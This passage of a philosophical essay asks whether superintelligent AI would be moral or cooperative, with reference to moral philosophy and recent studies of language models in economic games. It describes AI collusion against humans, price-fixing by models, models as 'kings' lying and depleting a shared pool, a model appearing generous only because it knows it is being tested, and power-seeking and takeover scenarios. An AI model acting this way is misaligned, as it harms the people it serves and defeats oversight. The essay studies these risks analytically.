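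A valid proof might also leave the AI's behaviour unchanged. People often hold contradictory beliefs and carry on, and an AI's planning might not depend on its beliefs about rights. The philosopher David Enoch raises a related objection to every attempt to derive morality from agency. Someone who learns that agents must accept morality can be content to be something slightly different, which does things but doesn't quite qualify as an agent. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld defends Gewirth's method against Enoch by describing its results as what agents must accept to understand themselves as agents, but an AI could be very dangerous without understanding itself that way.

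### Korsgaard and Nagel on other people's reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from reflection rather than from action, which is Gewirth's starting point. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason. They answer by appealing to identities they value, such as being a parent or a citizen. Korsgaard argues that these identities matter to us only because we are reflective beings who need reasons, so we must value our own humanity, meaning this reflective nature. She adds that people share reasons, as they share the meanings of words, so we must value the humanity of others too.

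Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a fully coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. It is hard to see what mistake in reasoning he must be making. Korsgaard would probably say that he fails to value what makes his own reasons count, but an agent might pursue its goal without ever asking what makes that goal count.

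Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) begins with prudence. A woman goes to the dentist today to avoid toothache next month, though nothing hurts now. According to Nagel, she can see that the present is only one time among others that are equally real, and likewise that she is only one person among others who are equally real. If her pain gives her a reason to stop it, then someone else's pain gives her a reason to stop that too.

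The usual reply is that the dentist's patient gets her reward later, whereas someone who makes a sacrifice for a stranger may get nothing. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it was common sense that the difference between one person and another is "real and fundamental", and he couldn't see how to prove that a rational person should disregard it.

### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

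Petersen thinks this difference would look much less fundamental to a piece of software. He begins by arguing that goals are vague. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible has to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the AI has used it all up. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its final goal is.

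The idea that an AI could learn a final goal has a problem. Any standard it used to judge the change would seem to have been its real goal all along, but without a standard the change would be arbitrary. Petersen's solution is that the AI adjusts its goals, plans and beliefs until they cohere, treating none of them as beyond revision. He thinks people do something like this when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to prefer good cheer to cash.

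The AI's goals also have to cohere over time. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, so even if his preference is irrational, it needn't make him unintelligent. Sharon Street describes a character with the same indifference, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. They would have to outwit her even though she knows the whole plan. Petersen says this looks like two agents at war in one body. Street was defending the indifference, however, and she also describes a stranger person who could have it without any conflict.

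Petersen then argues that an AI that can copy itself will find no sharp line between its own future self and a descendant that carries on its work, so it will aim its descendants at its own goals. It will also see that earlier agents, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs, so their intentions help determine what its goal is. People want paperclips for holding paper, so an AI built to make paperclips will make useful ones and leave some paper, and some people to use it. Even if one designer is a mad scientist who wants revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, there is no sharp line between her goals and other people's either. The AI therefore has to reconcile its goals with everyone's, and Petersen thinks that doing so plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

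The step from descendants back to designers seems to be the weakest. An agent protects its future goals because it wants to achieve them, and that gives it no reason to serve whatever produced it in the past. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led to more children, and they can use contraception without being incoherent. Petersen could reply that an AI unsure of its goal needs its designers' intentions as a guide. But the AI might fill in the details some other way, such as by choosing whichever kind of paperclip is easiest to make.

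Blurred boundaries between an AI and others don't remove every difference between them, either. An AI gives up nothing when it helps its copy, because the two want the same things, but an AI that wants to make paperclips may have to make fewer of them to help people.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. If the six main steps in his summary were independent and each had an 82% chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be about 30%. He also accepts that an AI could have a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making paperclips of one exact alloy, shape and size. That AI would have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says we would then "still be in serious trouble".

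### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

None of these arguments assumes that moral facts exist. Moral realists think they do, and that they are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding most kinds of fact, so it might find moral facts too.

An AI that discovered moral truths might not be motivated to act on them. Hume thought that beliefs can't make anyone act without some desire, and if he was right, this includes beliefs about what is good. Bostrom uses this view to support his orthogonality thesis but says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI could have other desires strong enough to override them, just as someone who believes eating meat is wrong may still eat it. The AI might also work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief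 or a desire.

An AI would learn a great deal about morality because it would need to predict what people would do. But it could know moral rules without feeling bound by them, just as a historian can know every rule of a duelling code without feeling any obligation to fight. Even if evolved intelligence always has values, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds, those values might be as far from human morality as a spider's.

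*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is much more hopeful about AI and ethics. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because reflective AIs would be more likely than people to find the moral truth and act on it. The blogger doesn't think intelligence is enough, and wants strong evidence before any handover that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy and will change their values for good reasons. The essay says that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be "extremely bad".

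The essay distinguishes caring about the good, whatever it turns out to be, from caring about some particular thing. An environmentalist may want to save forests and have no interest in hearing that something else matters more, while someone who wants to do whatever is right will change course when they learn what that is. So a moral discovery would probably motivate an AI that people had successfully built to care about the good, but an AI that cared about paperclips could make the same discovery and treat it as a fact irrelevant to its goal.

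Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral facts describe what we would care about after ideal reflection, they already give us reason to act, just as a man has reason not to drink from a glass that he would refuse if he knew it held poison. This argument may not give the second AI a reason to be moral. The man would refuse the glass because he already wants to live, but an AI that reflected perfectly might still want only paperclips. If so, either moral facts don't describe what every ideal reasoner would want, or they differ between agents.

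### Moral truths that do not favour people

An AI that found the moral truth and acted on it might still not treat people as they would like. Petersen's AI would try to reconcile the goals of all creatures, and chickens far outnumber people, so it might begin by closing chicken farms.

Larger conflicts are possible. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future beings with feelings to be digital, and cites Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. Under totalism, the value of a population depends only on its total welfare, so the best future might contain an enormous number of minds whose lives were barely worth living. Under critical-level theories, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold, so that same future might be worse than nothing. An AI convinced of totalism could conclude that it ought to replace eight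 billion people with far more digital minds that ran on the same energy.

Gewirth's principle would forbid this, because the people are agents and have a right to their lives. It would protect babies as future agents, though it gives less support for protecting someone with advanced dementia who will never act on a plan again. So people's safety under a perfectly moral AI would depend on which moral theory was true, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

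Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs use the rest of space for whatever turns out to be most valuable. This compromise should suit most people, who care mainly about what happens near Earth, and it would leave the AIs nearly all of space. But an AI that believed it had to produce as much welfare as possible would have a moral reason to want the solar system too. If people couldn't stop it from taking the solar system, the AI might think keeping the deal was wrong.

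## Whether greater intelligence leads to cooperation with the weak

Even if no argument can prove that an AI must be moral, very intelligent agents might still tend to get along, since fighting is wasteful and a superintelligence should be good at finding alternatives. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes the stronger claim that powerful agents with different goals nearly always help, avoid or ignore one another. The essay offers this as an answer to Bostrom's fable about sparrows who look for an owl chick to raise as their servant. But its claim is about "mutually-powerful agents", and the sparrows would have little power over a grown owl.

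The hope combines three claims: that advanced AIs would cooperate with one another, that they would cooperate with humans, and that their values would converge, which would leave less to fight about. AIs could easily cooperate with one another even if the other two claims were false.

### Agreements that leave people out

Two powerful AIs would have good reasons to cooperate. They could lose a great deal in a war, each would probably have something the other wanted, and they might be able to inspect each other's code, as the FairBot programs do. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to cooperate with people.

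In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. For example, people might ask one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines, not knowing that the designer wants staples and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved the designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain and people get no warning.

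This depends on AIs being able to verify commitments inside systems far more complicated than FairBot. But if they can't, there is also less reason to expect them to cooperate.

Trust between AIs can even make people less safe. Suppose two AIs control 50 units each and people control 20. If each AI fears that the other will attack while it is seizing the 20, the attempt might carry an expected loss of 30, so both leave people alone. If the AIs trust each other, they can take the 20 together, lose 2 between them and end up with 59 each.

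Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite a study in which language models set prices in a simulated market. Nobody had told the models to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level, cooperating as sellers at the customers' expense.

People could ask a friendly AI to represent them in negotiations with other AIs and to read those AIs' code. But they would first need an AI they could trust. Its loyalty would have to come from its goals, because intelligence alone wouldn't make it take their side.

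### Whether reasoning makes models more cooperative

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary language models from four developers with versions that reason at length before answering, using economic games. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the story of the two caps, multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. In the dictator game, a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none and can't respond.

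Each model played each game 100 times. In the table, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second for the one that reasons at length:

| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the pot | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
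| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step. It contributed to the pot 96% of the time when it answered at once, but only 33% after fifteen steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again reduced its contributions by more than half.

GPT-4o and o1 then played in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained an average of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate fell from about 58% to below 50%.

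These results count against the idea that thinking harder automatically makes an AI cooperative. They don't show that o1 was bad at pursuing points, because in a single round a player who keeps the points ends up with more whatever the others do, and the prompts described future interactions only as uncertain. The effect also varied greatly between models. Extended thinking hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without it.

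The dictator game comes closest to the position of people under a dominant AI, because the partner can do nothing in return. A player who wanted only points would give nothing, yet the reasoning models gave between 28 and 42 points on average. o1 gave 42 points to a helpless partner in the dictator game but cooperated with an equal partner in the prisoner's dilemma only 16% of the time. An agent that respected others for their power would be unlikely to do this. o1 may have treated the dictator game as a question about fairness and the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook problem with a known solution.

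Results from other studies are also mixed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people. In one, the early model GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for humans. In another, agents played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Agents that reasoned better came closer to the theoretical solution, in which the proposer keeps almost everything.

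*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models based their choices heavily on their partner's strategy and seemed better at telling apart dilemmas that look alike. This behavior is closer to Tit for Tat than to plain greed. But an agent that cooperates in response to its partner's strategy may stop cooperating when the partner's choices no longer affect it.

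### Games in which one player has more power

A weak player can also lose by bargaining badly. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had models play an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when it made proposals to the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, far more than it would have earned from an even split. GPT-4.1 mini could refuse offers but had trouble getting better ones, and people negotiating with a superintelligence might have the same trouble.

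*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld help even when they lost nothing by giving it. The researchers examined 8,807 passages of private reasoning and concluded that these models withheld help deliberately, not because they had misunderstood the task. The model o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. The paper acknowledges that such passages may rationalise a choice rather than explain it. If o3's passages do explain its choices, it withheld help to get something in return, and would give none to a partner with nothing to offer.

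*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game in which one player has direct power over the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is permanently lost. A player's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

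Borah compared a game among equals with three unequal ones. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool. Each model played each version five times, and these are the shares of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds:

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
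|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by an average of 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Gemini-3.1-Flash was an exception. As king, it took only about 15% of what the others left, and its pool survived every time.

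Most of the kings hurt themselves as well as the other players, so their behavior may not show that power makes these models selfish. Suppose the other three players take $30 between them each round. A king that takes another $30 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. It earns $25 a round, or $300 over the whole game. A king that takes the remaining $90 at once earns $30 and then nothing. Olson's settled bandit would never take everything at once. The models could usually solve this problem on paper. When Borah asked the six in the table to choose between taking everything now and earning more over several rounds, each got at least 92% of the answers right.

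The more successful kings are worrying for a different reason. In surviving games that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. A self-interested player would do this if it knew how many rounds remained, as the models did. An AI that keeps its agreements until it no longer needs anyone would follow the same plan.

### What the games can show

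None of these experiments tests an AI pursuing its own goals. The points are worth nothing to the models outside the game, and developers trained the models on human writing and rewarded them for being helpful. Li and Shirado suggest that this training explains the ordinary models' generosity. More speculatively, they trace the selfishness to reasoning techniques that researchers first developed to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

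*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) supports the view that training matters most. The models it tested played competitive games similarly and close to what theory recommends, but their rates of cooperation differed by a factor of 48. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

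So far, AIs seem to be converging in skill but not in values. *AGI Ruin* suggests why. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But a goal that fits every training example and goes wrong elsewhere produces no error for training to correct. Unless moral insight changes their goals, different AIs could therefore become equally intelligent and still want different things. They might make their goals more alike by bargaining, as the AIs that wanted paperclips and thumbtacks did, but a compromise between those two goals still gives no weight to people's interests.

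If training can make a model generous, developers may be able to build AIs that treat the weak well. That would be a reason to trust good training, but it would tell us little about how intelligence affects an AI whose aims don't include human welfare. An AI that knew people were testing it would also have a selfish reason to look generous. A decisive experiment would have to give an AI a real chance to escape human control permanently, and nobody could run that safely.

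### The case against solipsistic training

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of building AI makes cooperation unlikely. They call it solipsistic because it ignores how others will react to the AI. Developers train AIs on fixed data and score them on fixed tests, in which other people and programs are only things to predict. An AI built this way might solve every problem that doesn't change in response to it, yet do badly among others who do.

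In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, three AI services compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco and learn to make fake bookings. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, restaurants that are officially full have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, though every system did what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on a good stable arrangement when several are possible, so the word covers more than kindness or keeping bargains.

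They also describe mathematically when an AI's strategy undermines itself. Making the strategy slightly more aggressive has a direct effect, which is a gain if everyone else behaves as before. It also has an indirect effect, because others respond:

change in the AI's results = direct gain − harm from others' responses.

If the direct gain is 10 and the responses take away 15, the AI ends up 5 worse off, even though its training scores kept rising.

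Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not reliably predict the responses and allow for them, because it would have no data from a world containing anything like it, people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. They add that in an open society people must be able to challenge important decisions, so an AI that imposed its plans would lack legitimacy even if its predictions were right.

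This is a good argument about AIs that people can still resist, but it is much weaker for a dominant AI, because the proof depends on people's responses harming the AI. If people could take away only 1 of the 10, the AI would still gain from aggression. The point about legitimacy has the same limit. Arrangements that people consider illegitimate break down because people resist or withdraw, and a dominant AI might not need to care if they did.

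Some of the paper's own examples suggest that resistance could weaken over time. Radiologists who rely on AI may get worse at catching the errors it misses, and people who habitually use satellite navigation form poorer mental maps. Both groups are adapting to the technology in a way that makes them more dependent on it.

Trivedi and colleagues propose a three-part remedy. Developers should test AIs against people and programs that change their strategies in response, rather than on fixed benchmarks. They should design institutions along with the AIs, such as reputation systems and market rules that reward cooperation and adapt as the AIs do. They should also favor tools that give people more options over tools that decide for them, so that people keep the skills they need to stay in charge.

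The last proposal would help preserve people's bargaining power. But testing and training an AI against partners who respond might teach it that cooperation benefits it only when its partners can retaliate. To teach it to cooperate with the helpless as well, developers would have to include helpless partners and reward the AI for treating them well. That would give the AI a new aim instead of showing it that decency serves the aims it already has.

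*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an aim of this kind into AI. The AI would look for arrangements that everyone affected would agree to, using rules of thumb when a full calculation would take too long. The proposal excludes agreements that rest on coercion, but, as with Gauthier's proviso, a self-interested AI would need a further reason to accept that restriction.

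### How often an AI's goals would conflict with ours

Cooperation would matter less if an AI's goals rarely brought it into conflict with people. Bostrom and others expect conflict because some things, such as resources, are useful for almost any goal, and many later writers say the same of power in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests this idea by working out what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, and may accept some risk to get it.

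Real choices are rarely that simple, because most options rule out some outcomes. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict which one random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An AI can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An AI that likes every outcome except one will rule that one out, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes. An AI that wants only one outcome will raise that outcome's chance to 1/2, because ruling out a different one would leave the chance at only 1/3. We can't say which kind of power an AI will want without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

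So the general argument may predict little about an AI in a world with many strong parties, where a grab for power is dangerous and rules out other things the AI might want. But near-absolute power would tempt nearly any agent, because it would let the agent bring about almost any outcome it wanted with near certainty. Tarsney allows that an AI might still decline such power if it expected to do very well without it or if the drawbacks of trying were too great. An AI that only wanted to avoid a few bad outcomes might well expect to do well without it, though one that wanted as many paperclips as possible probably would not.

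One person can gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings just by speaking up. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. People would not defer to an AI that wanted their power stations for making paperclips, so it could get them only if people couldn't stop it.

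Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals. Training might give them an aversion to seeking power, or goals close enough to ours that their power would do no harm. For an AI without such training, the argument that it will try to seize power is strongest when it has a good chance of dominating everyone, which is also when it would have the least to gain from cooperating with people.
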